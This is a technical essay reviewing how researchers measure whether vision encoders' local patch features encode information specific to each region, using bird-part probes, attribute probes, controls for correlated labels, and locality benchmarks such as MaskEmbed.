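The paper doesn't report the share of positives, but we can estimate it roughly from the geometry. If the squares are measured on the resized image, a single click falls within the receptive fields of about 16 of the 196 positions, or 8%. Under a stricter rule that counts only each position's 8-pixel cell, about five positions, or 2.6%, would be positive. A probe that ignored the features and marked every position as positive would then have an F1 of 0.15 under the first rule or 0.05 under the second. A trained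 probe can do worse, since training minimises cross-entropy rather than maximising F1, and when positives are rare the probe may hardly ever mark one.

### Scores for different training methods

Sylvain and colleagues compared several ways to train the same encoder. One trains it as an ordinary supervised classifier of species. Three train it to reconstruct images from a compressed code: the variational autoencoder (VAE), its variant β-VAE, and the adversarial autoencoder (AAE). The others are versions of Deep InfoMax (DIM), which makes local features share information with the global feature. AMDIM does this across differently altered copies of an image. CMDIM, which they introduced in this study, has probability *p* of pairing local features with the global feature of another photograph of the same species.

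They also trained each encoder again with an additional loss on the local features. This loss trains the feature at each position to predict either the attributes of the species (the attribute version) or the species itself (the label version). The table gives the parts scores and the same encoders' accuracy on the 50 unseen species, where chance accuracy is 2%.

| Training method | Parts F1, no local loss | Parts F1, attribute loss | Parts F1, label loss | Zero-shot accuracy (%), no local loss | Zero-shot accuracy (%), attribute loss |
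|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.198 | 0.368 | 0.284 | 27.44 | 32.17 |
| VAE | 0.070 | 0.334 | 0.265 | 12.13 | 13.46 |
| β-VAE | 0.067 | 0.353 | 0.255 | 12.03 | 12.85 |
| AAE | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.024 | 9.12 | 12.36 |
| DIM | 0.235 | 0.393 | 0.304 | 24.42 | 32.54 |
| AMDIM | 0.311 | 0.406 | 0.319 | 24.42 | 30.29 |
| CMDIM, *p* = 1 | 0.313 | 0.406 | 0.314 | 29.24 | 30.08 |
| CMDIM, *p* = 0.5 | 0.295 | 0.397 | 0.321 | 29.67 | 35.15 |
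| CMDIM, *p* = 0.1 | 0.315 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 27.03 | 32.35 |

The reconstruction models trained without a local loss may score no better than a probe that ignores the features. The supervised encoder does somewhat better, and most versions of DIM reach about 0.3. Even the best score, 0.406, is modest, since a probe with equal precision and recall at that level would be wrong about six in ten of the positions it marks and miss about six in ten of the true ones.

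The attribute loss raises the score for every method except AAE, whose score stays about the same (0.086 and 0.085). The label loss lowers AAE's score to 0.024. These results contradict the claim in the text of Microsoft Research's *Learning local and compositional representations for zero-shot learning* (2020) that local losses increase the parts score for the generative models too. The paper's summary is more accurate, since it notes that AAE's score goes down. The label loss also doesn't help CMDIM with *p* = 0.1, whose score drops from 0.315 to 0.312, though a difference that small could easily be noise.

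### The correlation with zero-shot accuracy

Sylvain and colleagues used a prototypical network to recognise unseen species. The network learns to map the encoder's global feature and each species' list of attributes into a common space, then assigns a photograph to the species whose attributes are nearest to the photograph's feature. Across the encoders, the correlation between the parts score and zero-shot accuracy is 0.73, which they take as evidence that encoders that capture local information well generalise better.

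They note that the relationship fails for reconstruction models. With the attribute loss, the VAE's parts score rises from 0.070 to 0.334, above that of any encoder without a local loss, but its accuracy rises only from 12.13% to 13.46%. They say this is because a model that has to reproduce every pixel, including the background, must keep a lot of information that is useless for telling species apart. The choice of layers probably matters too. The parts probe uses the third layer, while the prototypical network uses the final global feature, and information present at the third layer may not reach that feature.

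The small change in the VAE's accuracy may not be real. *Zero-Shot Learning from scratch (ZFS)*, an earlier workshop paper by Sylvain, Petrini and Hjelm (2019), has no parts probe but tests how the same local losses affect zero-shot accuracy. There the basic VAE scored 14.52% without a local loss, 14.44% with the attribute loss and 15.08% with the label loss. In the main study, the label loss lowered its accuracy to 10.27%. So differences of a point or two between these encoders don't mean much.

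The correlation of 0.73 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The tables list 28 encoders trained with different combinations of method and local loss, and leaving out the nine reconstruction models lowers the correlation only slightly, to 0.67. But it largely disappears among encoders with the same kind of local loss. Of the remaining encoders, the correlation is about 0.2 among the seven without a local loss, about zero among the six with the label loss, and about −0.3 among the six with the attribute loss. These groups are too small to rule out a relationship. Still, most of the 0.67 comes from the local losses, above all the attribute loss, which tend to raise both numbers. We should expect the attribute loss to improve accuracy whatever its effect on locality, because the zero-shot test matches photographs to species by their attributes.

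Another measure in the study doesn't use the positions of parts, but it predicts accuracy better. Sylvain and colleagues call a feature compositional if it can be built from simpler pieces. To measure this, they learn one vector for each attribute, add up the vectors for a bird's attributes, and compute how far the sum is from the image's feature. They divide this error by the error they get with random attributes, so a lower ratio means a more compositional feature. The ratio's correlation with accuracy is −0.90 on CUB, −0.60 on Animals with Attributes 2 and −0.30 on the SUN scenes.

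### What a high parts score leaves open

Microsoft Research defends the parts score as a proxy for locality by arguing that if a probe on a model's features can tell where a part is and where it isn't, the model must encode local structure. This argument seems right, though limited. A feature that is the same at every position couldn't produce a map of the beak. In the basic encoder, a third-layer feature depends on only 22 by 22 pixels, so the probe can't be detecting a beak at the other end of the bird.

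But the score doesn't measure whether the information is *specific* to the patch, which the definition requires. Suppose one feature encodes only which parts are present at its position, and another also encodes the species, the colour of the whole bird and the kind of background. A linear probe can give zero weight to the extra information, so both features have the same F1. With a 22-pixel receptive field, that information would have to be something that can be inferred from the patch, such as the species of a bird with unmistakable feathers, but in a transformer it could be about anything in the image.

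This matters for the encoders with the highest scores, because their training pushes image-wide information into the local features. DIM rewards a local feature for sharing information with the global one, and CMDIM rewards it for encoding what all photographs of a species have in common. Sylvain and colleagues admit that this is "somewhat contrary" to their definition of locality. They conclude that locality isn't enough and that local features must also share information with each other.

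The attribute loss is an even clearer case, because its target is the same 312 numbers at every position of the photograph. A feature over the tail has to predict the colour of the beak, and a feature over the sky has to predict the attributes of both. The loss doesn't use the positions of parts, yet it produces the largest gains in the parts score. The encoder probably learns to distinguish patches by how much they reveal about the species, and a beak reveals much more than a piece of sky. If so, the features detect parts better because they were trained to predict attributes of the whole bird.

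The score also doesn't show how finely the features distinguish parts. In a small crop, the beak, forehead, crown, throat and eye can all fall within one 22-pixel field, so a feature that only signalled "head" would correctly predict several parts. Scores for each part and a table of which parts the probes confuse would help to tell a head detector from a beak detector, but the paper gives only the average.

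There is also no baseline from an untrained encoder, so it's hard to say how much of the supervised encoder's 0.198 is due to training. Random convolutional weights still pass on colours and edges, from which a linear probe could learn something about beaks. Some recent work includes this control, such as *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), which runs its probes on both the vision transformer DINOv3 and a copy with random weights.

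### Heatmaps and the Parts ratio

The study has a second way to examine local features, which needs no part labels. It takes the global feature $G$ of one photograph and the local features $L$ of another, and asks how well each pair matches. The score is an estimate of pointwise mutual information:

$$\log\frac{p(G,L)}{p(G)\,p(L)} = \log\frac{p(L \mid G)}{p(L)}$$

It is high when a local feature is more likely to occur in a photograph with that global feature than in photographs generally. The estimate comes from the scoring network that MINE trains. Sylvain and colleagues normalise the scores over the positions of the second photograph and draw them as a heatmap.

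Their examples use the global feature of a Pacific loon. With the supervised encoder, the heatmaps highlight the tail of a horned grebe and the head of a tern. With the reconstruction models, the scores are high all over another photograph of a Pacific loon and all over a kingfisher with similar patterns and colours, but very low for a tree swallow against a plain green background. AMDIM's heatmaps highlight meaningful regions in only some photographs, while CMDIM's look much like the supervised ones, especially when *p* is high.

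These heatmaps are more informative about the global feature than about the local ones. A bright patch over the grebe's tail means that the local feature there closely matches the loon's global feature. That could be because both encode something about tails, or because both encode "dark water bird", which is most evident at the tail.

To go beyond a few examples, Sylvain and colleagues computed a Parts ratio for 20,000 pairs of photographs per family of models. They merged the 15 part maps into one map that marks any part, added up the scores at the marked positions, and divided by the total over all positions. They then correlated the ratio with the similarity of the two species' attributes and with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the photographs' pixels. They expected an encoder that captures meaning to concentrate its scores on the bird when the species are alike. They expected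 one that captures pixel statistics to give high scores everywhere when the photographs look alike, which would lower the ratio.

According to the main text, the VAEs behaved like the pixel-based kind: their ratio fell as pixel similarity rose and had no correlation with attribute similarity. Supervised and self-supervised models showed the reverse. But the caption of the detailed plots in the appendix describes the same two trends for all the models. The paper describes the correlations as not strong but significant, with *p*-values below one in a million. With 20,000 independent pairs, a correlation of about 0.035 would be enough to reach that level and would explain roughly 0.1% of the variation.

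The Parts ratio counts any part, so it mostly separates the bird from the background and, despite its name, has little to do with individual parts. It also depends on the bird's size. If all 196 positions had equal scores, the ratio would be 0.15 for a bird whose parts cover 30 positions and 0.51 for one whose parts cover 100, whatever the features contained.

### Averaging features or averaging predictions

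Sylvain and colleagues compared two ways of classifying birds from local features. In one, they averaged the features and classified the average. In the other, they classified each patch and averaged the predictions. They used their larger encoder, based on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and took the features from near its end, where receptive fields are wide. If every local feature encoded the species, a classifier could name the bird from any single patch, and the choice of method would hardly matter.

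On CUB, averaging features gave CMDIM with *p* = 1 a zero-shot accuracy of 34.11%, while averaging predictions gave 13.51%. The supervised encoder had 28.55% and 13.02%, and the VAE had about 8.3% either way. The difference for CMDIM was much smaller on Animals with Attributes 2 (49.66% and 48.16%) and on SUN (37.02% and 33.70%). The paper's explanation is that only a few patches in CUB show the bird's distinctive parts, while in SUN the whole picture shows the scene. Averaging features also loses surprisingly little accuracy compared with using the encoder's normal global feature, which had 35.80% on CUB.

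The gap suggests that the average contains evidence that individual patches lack, as we would expect if different features describe different parts. But the gap doesn't isolate this effect. If the classifier's scores were linear in the features, averaging the features before classification or the scores after it would give identical results, because the average of $Wx + b$ over patches is $W$ times the average feature, plus $b$. The gap must therefore come from a nonlinear step, such as converting scores to probabilities, or from differences in how the two classifiers were trained. Patches of sky may also do more harm by producing confident wrong predictions than by contributing slightly to an average feature.

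### Part probes on newer networks

The design of this comparison is still useful, although we can't infer much about current networks from the absolute scores of these small encoders. The architecture, photographs and probe were the same throughout, so differences in the parts score come from the training method, apart from chance variation between runs. Today's pretrained networks usually differ in amount of data, size and training method all at once. The narrow receptive field also ruled out evidence from distant parts of the image, which the patch tokens of a vision transformer can carry.

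Later researchers have used similar part labels. For example, *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) trains a part detector on CUB for research on visual explanations, projecting the annotated positions onto a 7 by 7 grid. It treats the left and right versions of a part as the same part, so the detector doesn't have to identify the side of the bird from a small patch.

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning*, removed distant evidence by cropping the photograph. They cut out a square around an annotated point, enlarged it to the size of a full image, and ran the network on that alone. The side of the square is the distance to the nearest other annotated point. They decided against taking patch tokens from the whole image because attention mixes the tokens, so a part's token could contain information about other parts. In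 the main experiments on CUB they used only the right eye, right leg, left wing and tail, which are far enough apart to leave some context around each. They report that using all the points led to the same conclusion.

They tested the resulting features by training a linear probe to identify the part. They also ranked all the crops by their similarity to a given crop and measured average precision, which is high when crops of the same part come first. With four equally common parts, a random ranking would score about 25%.

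| Network and training | Ranking by similarity (%) | Linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT, supervised | 35.0 | 90.9 |
| MoCo v3, matches different crops of an image | 50.8 | 93.8 |
| DINO, matches different crops of an image | 48.9 | 93.2 |
| MAE, reconstructs hidden pixels | 28.5 | 86.9 |
| CAE, predicts features of hidden patches | 58.0 | 89.5 |

The supervised network was the best of these five at recognising whole objects but did poorly in the ranking. Its features still contained information about parts, since its linear probe was right 90.9% of the time. A linear probe can ignore the bird's species or the colour of its surroundings, while similarity counts all the numbers in the vector together, so two eyes from different species can end up far apart. This makes a ranking a little closer to measuring information specific to a part, but it gives low scores to features that have the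 right information in a form that similarity doesn't reflect. CAE, for example, had the best ranking but a lower probe accuracy than DeiT.

Zhu and colleagues saw the same effect inside a single network. MoCo v3 has a small additional network called the projector, and training makes the projector's outputs agree across crops. On CUB parts, the ranking score fell from 50.8% before the projector to 28.4% after it, while on whole objects in another collection it rose from 40.6% to 56.0%. They take this as evidence that the projector turns a description of a part into a description of the object.

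Cropping guarantees where the evidence came from, but the feature of an enlarged crop isn't the patch token that the network computes when given the whole bird. The probe also only has to choose among four parts, with no option for when none is present. Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that some of the dataset's photographs are also in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may have trained on images in the probe's test set.

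The choice of readout can matter as much as the network. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) examines CLIP, which pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, and LLaVA, which gives image features to a large language model. When CLIP's text encoder was used to identify object parts, it did far worse than LLaVA. The paper attributes this mostly to the text encoder, which is better at extracting whole objects from the image features than at extracting parts.

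*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) contains the closest equivalent to the original part-presence probe on a current network. Ramachandram trains one attention query for each of 12 parts, after merging left and right, on the 1,024 patch tokens that a frozen DINOv3 computes for each CUB photograph. Each query scores each token by a weighted sum of the token's values, as in a linear probe, with adjustments for whether the patch is on the bird and where the part usually appears in the frame. The model then predicts each attribute from the query named after the relevant part, and the species from the attributes.

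To test whether each query attends to its part, Ramachandram checks whether the patch with the most attention lies within one patch of the part's annotated position. Every query has one such patch, so this measure, unlike F1, doesn't depend on how rare the part is. When he trained the model on attributes and species, with no part positions except their averages over the collection, the queries attended to the right place 8.0% of the time. This rose to 52.8% with annotated positions for only about 27 training photographs, and to 70.4% with positions for all the training photographs. So parts are fairly easy to locate from DINOv3's tokens, but training on attributes did not lead the queries to attend to them.

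This hardly affected the predictions. Species accuracy was 86.4% without the position training and 88.9% with it. For attributes he reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen example with the attribute scores higher than one without it. This was 73.3% without the position training and 75.7% with it. A query named "beak" could evidently predict beak attributes almost as well when its attention peaked elsewhere in the image.

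## Attribute probes when attributes are correlated

A part-presence probe tests whether a local feature shows that there is a beak at its position, and an attribute probe tests whether the feature can also be used to predict the beak's colour. To test locality, a researcher picks an attribute of one part and trains the same kind of probe on features from that part, other parts, the background and the whole image. Repeating this for more attributes gives a table with a row for each source of features and a column for each attribute. If the features were local and the attributes independent, probes would predict beak colour well from beak features but only at chance from wing and background features. Similarly, among the local features, only those from the wing would predict wing pattern well. The global feature could predict both.

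To make the rows comparable, it's best to use the same photographs for every row and, where possible, the same number of patches. A wing covers many more patches than a beak, so averaging over the wing gives a less noisy result, and the wing may be visible in photographs where the beak isn't. Each attribute also has to be one that can be determined from its part alone. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts CUB attributes by body part and assigns nine to the beak, but two of these give the beak's length relative to the head, which no feature confined to the beak could determine.

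### Beak colour with and without the species

Suppose that one column, beak colour, has an entropy of 1 bit across a collection, and 0.4 bits once the species is known, because beak colour varies within some species. The researcher trains one probe on each feature alone and another on the feature together with the species, then measures the cross-entropy of both on held-out photographs.

| Source of the feature | Bits left, feature alone | Apparent information | Bits left, feature and species | Information beyond species |
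|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Wing | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Whole image | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The wing feature predicts beak colour only because it helps to identify the species. On its own, it appears to carry more than half of the information about beak colour, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty any further once the probe has the species. The head feature removes 0.3 of the 0.4 bits of uncertainty that remain when the species is known, so it must contain information about the individual bird's beak or something that varies with it.

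The species already accounts for 0.6 bits, so even a feature that recorded beak colour perfectly could add only 0.4 bits. The last column therefore does not measure how much information the head feature contains about the beak.

Conditioning on species also leaves other shared causes in place. In some species the male has both a brighter beak and a brighter wing, so a wing feature that reveals the bird's sex would add information about the beak even if none of it came from the beak's pixels. Age and lighting can have the same effect. For example, a pale beak may look yellow to an annotator in evening light, and the wing feature may encode the same light. If the wing row above had 0.1 bits beyond species instead of zero, we couldn't tell from the table whether attention had brought the beak's colour to the wing or the wing had revealed the sex. We can't add sex and age to the baseline because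 CUB doesn't label either.

### What the labels describe

CUB's attributes have names like "black wing", but each label applies to a whole photograph. One worker labelled each photograph and rated their certainty about each attribute on a four-step scale. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, found these labels too noisy to use directly. For example, some workers might call a belly red and others rufous, a reddish brown. They replaced the labels with a majority vote within each species, so that if more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, all crows were. They then kept the 112 of 312 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote. They mention that the vote is wrong for some birds, because parts can be hidden and sexes and ages differ. Their labels have become the usual ones for concept bottleneck models, which are networks that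 predict attributes first and then use them to predict the species.

After the vote, species determines every attribute. In the example above, knowing the species would leave 0 bits instead of 0.4, so the last column would be zero in every row, including the head's. Conditioning on species therefore can't separate the head from the wing when the labels are class-level. Any feature that identifies the species can also score 100% on all 112 attributes.

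*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the attribute labels given to each species with those given to each photograph. The two agree on about 82% of photograph-attribute pairs. Keeping only the judgements that workers were most certain of, about 55% of pairs, raises agreement to only 84%. The causes of disagreement include parts that the photograph doesn't show, real variation within species and annotators' mistakes. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) looked only at attributes that a species is supposed to have. For 17 of these attributes, the photograph's label agreed just 57.5% of the time. The 82% figure is probably higher because it also counts absent attributes, which make up most of the 112 for any one species and on which the two kinds of label can easily agree.

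Koh and colleagues' networks predict the class-level attributes with about 97% accuracy. According to Saralajew and colleagues, a network can get well above 82% only by using cues to the species to predict attributes that are typical of it but not visible. This seems mostly right, but the 82% also reflects annotators' mistakes, which the majority vote often corrects. A network that detected every visible attribute correctly could therefore do somewhat better than 82% without identifying the species.

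Label errors can also make a good probe look bad. Ramachandram shows a bird with a blue body for which his model's six most confident predictions were all blue attributes, each with a probability of 1.00. None of the six matched CUB's labels, which put those regions in a different colour category. When labels like these are used for scoring, a probe that reads colour correctly can score lower than one that has learned which colour words go with which species.

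Other collections attach attributes to regions. *Real Classification by Description* (2024) tests CLIP on PACO, which labels the colour, material, pattern and reflectance of individual object parts, such as the black rim of a bowl. Visual Genome, which Michalkiewicz and colleagues use, has attributes for boxes around objects, and VAW adds labels for attributes that an object lacks. With region-level labels, a bowl with a black rim and a white base provides two examples with different answers from the same photograph, under the same light. A probe that relied on the object's class would have to give both the same colour. Such bowls are useful because the rim and base usually match, and the kind of object often gives away the material.

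### Testing on exceptions

If a probe relies on species, it should fail on birds whose beaks differ from what is usual for their species. But noisy labels make these birds hard to find. Suppose a species usually has a yellow beak, but 50 of 1,000 photographs show birds with black beaks, and annotators confuse the two colours 10% of the time. They will label 45 of the 50 black beaks as black, along with 95 of the 950 yellow ones. Only 32% of the 140 beaks labelled black are really black, and a probe that read every beak correctly would disagree with the label on the other 68%.

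Bader and colleagues generated their exceptions instead. Their collection, SUB, has 38,400 images of 33 species, each with one attribute changed. An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. So they had it draw two pictures from the same random noise, one of the jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. They first averaged the generator's noise predictions for the two pictures wherever these were similar, then let the pictures diverge. They used a separate model to check for the new attribute, kept the best tenth of the images, and dropped combinations that people judged unreliable.

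One concept bottleneck model that scored 96.9% on CUB's class-level attributes detected the new attribute in only 34.3% of these images. The same design trained on per-image labels did worse, at 27.1%, while human volunteers got 94.0%. Bader and colleagues also had models that match images with text choose among an attribute's possible values, such as different crown colours. SigLIP 2 chose the new value 40.0% of the time and the species' original value 23.4% of the time. Guessing would give 9.3% for each. People chose the new value 92.4% of the time on this task.

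These results are strong evidence that the models' predictions depend on the species. They are weaker evidence about what the features contain, because all the scores come from predictions for the whole image. A patch token over the yellow crown might still encode yellow even if the model predicts "blue". Checking this would require training probes on the tokens at the changed part.

### Holding out classes and combinations

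A probe can't memorise the beak colour of a species that is missing from its training set, but it may still be able to predict that colour from what it learned about similar species. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, collected images of 708 kinds of object with a usual colour, such as yellow for bananas. They converted the images to greyscale, evened out the brightness, and trained linear probes to predict which of ten colours was the usual one. They used the average of the patch tokens as the feature and tested each probe on kinds of object it had not been trained on.

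On these grey images, the probe was right 43.8% of the time for the base-sized DINOv2 and 48.0% for the largest. The base-sized model's probe was right 77.0% of the time on the colour originals, and always choosing the most common colour would be right 14.0% of the time. To check that no colour had survived, Chen and colleagues turned pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, grey. A probe predicted the new colour hardly better than always choosing the most common one would. The usual colour was still predictable, so the probes must have been relying on shape, texture and the kind of object. For four of the five encoders tested, up to about 55–65% of the predicted colours matched the usual colour of whatever object a second probe named.

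So a probe can still rely heavily on indirect prediction even when whole classes are held out. The grey images are also a useful control for any colour probe, since the score on them shows how well the probe can do without colour. There is no equally simple way to remove shape or pattern while leaving the rest of the object intact.

We can also hold out combinations of attributes. Suppose that all birds in the training set have either yellow beaks and barred tails or black beaks and plain tails, and we test a beak-color probe on birds with yellow beaks and plain tails. Both attributes predict the label equally well during training, so the probe may learn to use either one. Failure on the test would show that the probe used the tail, but the feature may contain both attributes. A fairer design makes all four combinations equally common in the training set, so that the tail doesn't predict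 the beak. This discards most of the data when exceptions are rare. If beak and tail agree in 900 of 1,000 birds, a balanced set can have at most 200 birds. Balancing also removes only the correlation with the tail, so the wing may still predict the beak.

### Shuffled labels and wrong regions

Shuffling the labels shows what a probe can score by chance. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) applies this control to features from 14 frozen encoders, including SigLIP 2, DINOv2 and CLIP, retraining each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers. On questions about local structure, the reported scores are 0.97 to 0.99, while 95% of the shuffled runs score below about 0.60, so the features clearly contain something relevant to the answer. But like the control tasks for language models, this test doesn't rule out correlated attributes, so the wing feature in our example would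 pass it too.

Shuffling labels only among birds of the same species would be a stricter test. This keeps the link between species and beak colour but breaks the link between the label and the individual bird. A probe needs information beyond the species to beat the shuffled runs by more than chance. The test is useless with class-level labels, because all birds of a species have the same label and the shuffle changes nothing.

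Labels can also come from pixel measurements instead of annotators. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a linear decoder to predict a patch's colour, edge directions, texture and other pixel statistics from its own token. It uses 10,000 ImageNet photographs for training and another 10,000 for testing. These labels are exact and describe only that patch. But neighbouring patches tend to look alike, so a token that mostly described its surroundings could also score well. We would want to compare the score with a wrong-region control, which decodes the same patch from tokens at various distances from it.

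### The Attribute Prototype Network

Some researchers have tried to train networks to use the right region. In *Attribute Prototype Network for Zero-Shot Learning*, Xu, Xian and colleagues (2020) wanted to recognise new species from their attributes and were worried about correlations between parts. Yellow crowns often go with yellow bellies, but a Scott's oriole has a black crown and a yellow belly. The researchers trained their network on class-level attributes, without part positions.

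The network learns one vector, called a prototype, for each attribute. It computes the dot product of the prototype $p_k$ with the local feature $f_{i,j}$ at every position, which gives a map of how well each position matches the attribute. The highest value in the map is the prediction:

$$\hat{a}_k = \max_{i,j}\,\langle p_k, f_{i,j}(x)\rangle$$

Sylvain and colleagues applied their attribute loss at every position. Xu and colleagues require only the best-matching position to predict a given attribute, so the network has more freedom to put different attributes in different places. They also add a decorrelation loss, which discourages prototypes for different body parts from using the same feature dimensions but allows prototypes for the same part to share them. A third loss keeps each map concentrated around its peak.

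To evaluate the maps, they drew a box around the peak, a quarter of the bird's width and height, and checked whether it overlapped enough with a box around the annotated part. The table gives the percentage of parts located correctly and the accuracy on unseen species. The last row is an older detector, SPDA-CNN, which learned from part positions.

| Training | Head | Wing | Leg | Back | Average of six parts | Accuracy on unseen species (%) |
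|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species classification only | 24.2 | 36.0 | 16.5 | 27.2 | 30.7 | 70.0 |
| + attribute loss | 38.8 | 31.6 | 30.2 | 25.2 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| + decorrelation loss | 60.2 | 52.1 | 42.4 | 25.9 | 49.0 | 71.8 |
| + compactness loss | 64.1 | 55.9 | 50.5 | 30.5 | 52.8 | 72.0 |
| SPDA-CNN | 90.9 | 64.8 | 79.7 | 75.9 | 73.6 | – |

The attribute loss alone improved localisation only a little. Most of the gain came with the decorrelation loss, which suggests that correlation between attributes was a large part of the problem. The first row isn't quite comparable with the next three, because its maps come from a different visualisation method. Accuracy on unseen species rose by only two points in total, so the network could recognise birds nearly as well when its attribute maps peaked in the wrong places. Ramachandram's model showed the same pattern.

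Xu, Xian and colleagues (2022), in *Attribute Prototype Network for Any-Shot Learning*, added a step that crops and enlarges the informative part of the photograph. This raised the average only to 53.4%. The head improved to 68.7%, but the wing dropped to 49.2%. They also report 79.9% with larger boxes, but each has half the area of the box around the whole bird, which makes the part much easier to hit. The improved network still sometimes confused a yellow belly with a yellow breast, and in a photograph of a rat it mistook the cage bars for stripes.

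These scores show where the best match is, but the feature there can also contain information from elsewhere in the image, because the network is a 101-layer ResNet whose late features have wide receptive fields.

### Leakage between parts in current encoders

The most direct version of the region-by-attribute table for current encoders comes from Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*. They had a network divide each object into parts, averaged the encoder's patch tokens over each part, and trained a linear probe on each average to predict the attributes of all the parts. They summarise the results for a part $g$ by its part specificity:

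$$\text{PS}_g = \text{mAP}_g(\text{right part}) - \text{mAP}_g(\text{wrong parts})$$

Here $\text{mAP}_g$ is the mean average precision on the attributes of part $g$, with the images ranked by the probe's score. With DINOv3, the head and wing features each predicted the other part's attributes almost as well as that part's own features did.

Aniraj and colleagues point out that specificity can be low for two reasons. Attention may have moved information from the head into the tokens over the wing, or birds with different heads may also have different-looking wings. To separate these, they also ran a version with early masking, in which a second transformer processes each part alone, so the wing's patches exchange information only with one another and with their own summary tokens. Anything the resulting features predict about the head must come from the correlation between heads and wings.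 If the ordinary features predict more, the excess is evidence of leakage between parts. Early masking raised specificity substantially, so they conclude that leakage is widespread in the encoders they tested, on three datasets.

For X-rays, where a fracture can be on any bone, the measure is instead how often the part whose features give the highest score for the attribute overlaps the region that annotators marked.

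I think early masking is the best of these controls, because it doesn't require a list of everything that heads and wings have in common. But the masks come from features of the whole image, so the outline of the wing mask might reveal a little about the rest of the bird. A transformer may also produce worse features when it is given only a wing. The masked score would then understate the correlation and make the leakage look larger than it is.

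Saralajew and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with BagNets, convolutional networks whose features each depend only on a patch of up to 33 by 33 pixels. They trained both to predict CUB's attributes, then tested how well a probe could identify the species from the predicted attributes. Accuracy fell from 72% with the ResNet to 43% with the BagNets, so much of the information about species had depended on larger regions. But when they trained a BagNet on class-level labels, it used the head to predict attributes of the body, wing and tail, presumably because the head helps to identify the species.

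## Predicting the same labels for patches and for whole images

The head and wing probes compare regions one attribute at a time. Local and image-wide information can also be compared by using one list of labels for both, and predicting from a network's features which labels apply to each patch and which apply to the whole image. Covert, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark this way in *Locality Alignment Improves Vision-Language Models*. Vision-language models pass an image encoder's tokens to a language model, and they often make basic mistakes about where things are. The researchers suspected that encoders trained with one label or caption per image don't record what is at each position.

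### Two recall scores

The benchmark uses COCO photographs with masks that assign each pixel one of 183 labels, which cover objects such as dogs and backgrounds such as grass. About 118,000 photographs are used for training and 5,000 for testing. The encoder stays frozen. A local probe predicts which classes appear in each patch, and a global probe predicts which classes appear anywhere in the image. Covert and colleagues score both by macro-averaged recall, computing recall for each class and then averaging over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one such as sky.

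The two scores are on different scales, even though the labels are the same. Suppose one photograph has a dog covering 90 patches and another has a dog covering 10. If an encoder makes the large dog easy to detect and the small one impossible, local recall for dogs is 90% and global recall is 50%. If it makes only one patch of each dog recognisable, local recall is 2% and global recall can be 100%. So a local score below the global one doesn't by itself show that the encoder has lost information about position.

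Recall also ignores false positives. A probe that could detect which classes were in a photograph, but not where, could mark all of them at every patch and get perfect local recall. The training loss penalises wrong marks, which discourages this but doesn't rule it out for classes that usually cover most of the image. If sky covers 60% of the patches whenever it appears, a probe without location information should give it a probability of 0.6 at every patch of a photograph that contains sky. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would mark every patch as sky and get perfect recall for that class. The same probe would never mark a bird that covers 5% of the patches. Most classes cover small areas, so averaging over 183 classes reduces the effect, but reporting precision alongside recall would make the local score easier to trust.

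### Relative locality

Covert and colleagues ran the benchmark on 19 pretrained models. To separate locality from general quality, they fitted a trend line to the local scores as a function of the global ones and looked at how far each model was from it. They call this relative locality. Measured vertically, it is

$$\text{relative locality} = \text{local score} - (a + b \times \text{global score})$$

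where $a$ and $b$ describe the line. If models with a global score of 50 typically have a local score of 42, for example, a model with 50 and 45 has a relative locality of 3.

MAE and DINOv2 are among the models above the line, and their training rewards keeping patch-level information. MAE has to reconstruct the pixels of hidden patches, and part of DINOv2's loss requires its token for a hidden patch to match the one that a second network computes from the complete image. If Covert and colleagues are right about the cause, encoders trained only with whole-image objectives should tend to fall lower. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) makes the same point about CLIP's kind of training, noting that the contrastive objective, which brings matching images and captions together, supervises only the pooled vector. The patch tokens still have to contribute something useful to that vector, but the loss doesn't require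 each one to describe its own patch.

A model can be above the line because its local score is high or because its global score is low, so relative locality can't replace the two scores. Relative locality also depends on which other models are compared. With 19 models, adding a few weak or unusual encoders could tilt the line and change the sign of relative locality for a model close to it. Pretrained models differ in data and size as well as training objective, so their positions don't show which of these factors is responsible.

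### MaskEmbed and CLIPSelf

Changing the training of one encoder gets around part of this problem. Covert and colleagues' method, MaskEmbed, continues the training of a pretrained encoder without any new labels:

1. A frozen copy of the original encoder, $f$, receives the photograph with a random set of patches hidden and produces its usual output.
2. The encoder in training, $g$, receives the complete photograph and computes its patch tokens.
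3. The procedure hides the tokens at the same positions, and a small decoder $h$ has to predict the frozen copy's output from the tokens that are left.

With $m$ for the hiding step, the training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(m(g(x))) - f(m(x)) \rVert^2$$

If the visible tokens cover the dog's head, they must contain enough information to reproduce what the original encoder computes from the head alone. This rewards region information but doesn't directly penalise a token for also encoding something about the rest of the image, because the decoder can ignore that extra information.

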